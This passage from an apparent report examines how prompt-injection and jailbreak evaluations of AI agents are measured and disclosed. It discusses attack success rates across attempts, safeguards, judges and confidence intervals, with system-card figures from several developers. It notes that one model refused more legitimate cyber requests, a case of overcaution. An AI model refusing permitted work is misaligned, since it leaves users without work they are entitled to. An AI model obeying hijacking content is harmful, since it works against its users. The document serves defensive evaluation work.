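- whether an attack means a goal or an attempt (in the full test, the agent blocked 98.8% of attempts but protected only 95.5% of goals);
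- whether any of the attacks would have worked without the defence;
- whether the attacker had prepared for this defence;
- who judged the runs, and how many successes the judge tends to miss;
- how much ordinary work the defence blocks;
- which version the developer tested, and whether it ran other tests that went worse.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers many of these items, but mainly for tests of what a model can do. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices in three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The last stage includes quantifying uncertainty, sharing results for individual items, qualifying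 claims and, as an emerging practice, publishing transcripts. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and the main international guidance, published in July, still cites the draft.

That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it as the network's first best-practice document. It largely agrees with the NIST draft, but this isn't independent confirmation, because it builds on that draft. NIST (2026) had also already described the network's preliminary consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts.

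The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* addresses outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends running several trials per item, reporting an interval or standard error, and comparing an automatic judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also recommends keeping the logs of both the model and the judge, and recording the model version, the provider, the settings and whether safeguards were on. These steps would improve a report on prompt injection, but the document excludes red teaming and refers readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing agents, so the invented email test is outside its scope. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still publish "blocks 100% of attacks" above a correct table.

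The network suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final result. Separating the two sets is sound, but in a safety test with 200 goals, this split leaves only 40 to 60 for the reported rate, too few for a strong claim even if no attack succeeds. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more.

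The other recommendation is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, since a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. This can catch faults, but the evaluator should also check some of the results that match, so that the audit isn't one-sided.

The European Union's requirement is more general. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network notes. Internal validity means that the result reflects the thing under test, not a fault in the test. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. In the model report, the controls and the judge's error rates are evidence of internal validity, and the source of the goals is evidence of external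 validity. The version, settings and stopping rule help another team reproduce the test.

Guidance for other kinds of test is starting to appear. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in November 2026 and is seeking comments until 22 February on the draft, which covers how to measure how much AI helps people carry out a task.

### Reliability as a separate result

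Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the NIST draft focuses too much on average scores. It asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective with four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The comment describes these findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

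Consistency matters because agents with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same ten, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any task on each run. A user can learn to keep the ten hard tasks away from the first agent, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way. Running each task once would not reveal this difference, but if each task runs five times, the first agent completes 90 tasks in all five runs and the second only about 59.

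The Princeton researchers therefore want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Their five runs per task are enough to expose an agent that often changes its behaviour, but not to find rare failures. An agent that fails a task 1% of the time will pass all five runs 95% of the time.

Their point about severity also applies to attack tests, and is consistent with CAISI's advice to look at each hijacking task separately. The model report above doesn't distinguish mild failures from serious ones, and would be better with a column showing the worst action on each of the nine goals reached. The researchers also found that wrong answer keys distort measures of self-knowledge, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known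 grading errors from a customer service benchmark, almost every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved.

### What system cards report

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's recent cards give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts and kinds of work. The technology news site VentureBeat reported on the card for Claude Opus 4.5, then on those for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the result for browser agents:

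| Model and setting | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63.0% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | not quoted | 57.1% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 7.03% | not quoted |
| Opus 4.8, coding, safeguards on | 2.09% | not quoted |
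| Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5, browser | not quoted | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Reporting rates for several numbers of attempts improves on reporting a single rate. If each attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success on every goal, the rate for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts would have been 99% instead of 63%, so some goals were much harder to reach than others. The rates with safeguards on and off provide a control for the safeguards.

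Apart from the browser result, these figures are missing the number of goals, which a reader needs to calculate an interval. For Opus 4.6, the smallest number of goals that gives both 78.6% and 57.1% is 14, with 11 reached without safeguards and 8 with them. If that is the true number, the Wilson intervals are 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%, and the three-goal difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42 in Fisher's test, and at best 0.25 in a paired one). The result would be more convincing if the true number were a larger multiple of 14. Developers should report the number so that readers don't have to infer it.

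A reported number of attempts can also be ambiguous. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment had a "0% success rate across 200 attempts". If that means 200 attempts in total, the upper bound on the one-attempt success rate is 1.5%. If it means 200 attempts at each of, say, 40 goals, the result is much stronger, but an attacker might still be able to reach as many as 7% of similar goals within 200 attempts.

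The browser result for Opus 5 has a clear denominator. Attackers had no successes in 129 scenarios, so the upper bound on their success rate is 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and the test works. The Opus 4.8 card gives some evidence that the test works. It describes professional red-teamers attacking that model in 129 web environments Anthropic had kept out of training, and VentureBeat's headline figure was a 31% success rate before safeguards engaged. The matching number suggests that Anthropic used the same environments for Opus 5. If so, the test can evidently detect a hijacked agent. It is still unclear whether the attackers worked on Opus 5 directly or reused attacks that had succeeded on an older model.

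Comparisons between cards are risky for the same reason. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Opus 4.6 has a rate of 17.8% in what sounds like a similar setting. The newer model may be weaker, or the attacks may have become stronger. Running the old model on the new test would show which. The Gray Swan figures include this kind of comparison. Within 15 attempts, Opus 4.8 failed 5.5% of the time and Opus 5 failed 2.0%.

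A report on misuse that gives a refusal rate for malicious requests should also give one for benign requests, as a control. Anthropic does this for Sonnet 5. In cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. A system card that gave only the first result would make the change look like an improvement with no drawback.

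OpenAI and Google give readers different figures. VentureBeat contrasted Anthropic's 153-page Opus 4.5 card, which gives multi-attempt rates, with OpenAI's 60-page GPT-5 card, which also reported resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI later included a denominator for GPT-6 Astra, reporting 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, but those flags concern the model's own conduct, not attacks on it. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues' research paper specifies that the 34% attack success rate is for a budget of 320 attempts.

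Anthropic's card has the most direct comparison of the developers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, so the card says attacks are ten times as likely to succeed against Sol, according to Schneier on Security. That ratio could be quite different for one attempt or 200. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. The comparison is more credible because an outside firm, Gray Swan, built the test. But Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's attack tool on its own models, so they may have had more exposure to that style of attack than their rivals. The card would be more convincing if it said how much each developer had used Gray Swan's attacks before the test.

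### Objections to fuller disclosure

Developers have reasons to publish less than the model report contains. The extra work is the weakest of them, because the developer already knows the version, settings, counts and exclusions when the test ends. Only the controls and the human review add work, and both can be small. In the invented test, a developer could replace the 2,000 control runs with 50 single attempts on different goals. Sixteen successes would put the undefended one-attempt rate between 21% and 46%, which is enough to show that the attacks work.

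Human review is harder to cut. Reading the 431 runs in the example, at five minutes each, would take about 36 hours. A small team that doesn't have the time can still publish the judge's raw count and state that nobody has checked it. The network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should put first. The numbers of goals, attempts and successes are good candidates, because they take no extra work to report and a confidence interval can't be calculated without them.

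Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold some information. Test items lose their value once they enter training data, and a company may not want to reveal its internal instructions. It can still publish counts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale keeps the data private, but reports that it tested roughly 30 models and that the best were right about 67% of the time. If that rate covers all 600 questions, a reader can calculate an interval of 63% to 71% without seeing the questions.

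Outsiders can't check whether the questions and answers are any good. One solution is to let someone else hold the data. NIST's AITE programme tests models on datasets that the developers never see, and it applies the same metrics to every model, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. CAISI is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A developer acting alone can publish a cryptographic hash of its test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the developer later retires the test and releases the file, anyone can use the hash to check that the items are the original ones.

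The most serious objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers. This objection applies to the text of successful attacks, especially ones the developer hasn't fixed, and much less to rates. Attackers can learn where to look from a card that shows a weak spot in graphical interfaces. But at a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 69% chance of finding the weakness in six tries anyway. Customers deciding whether to give an agent access to their files are unlikely to run that experiment, so they gain more from the figure than attackers do.

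Describing a rare but severe weakness, such as a technique that works once in 10,000 attempts but gives full control of the agent, could save attackers a lot of effort. The developer can withhold the technique until it has a fix, include the successes in the published count, and state that it has withheld details of some attacks.

If the attacks are already public, there is little reason to withhold anything. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six jailbreak defences with 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and released all 13,800 records. One defence, a filter that looks for statistically unusual text, detected nothing in 3,000 records. Those records must include many repeats of the same prompts, but because they are public, readers can group them by prompt and calculate the right confidence interval themselves.
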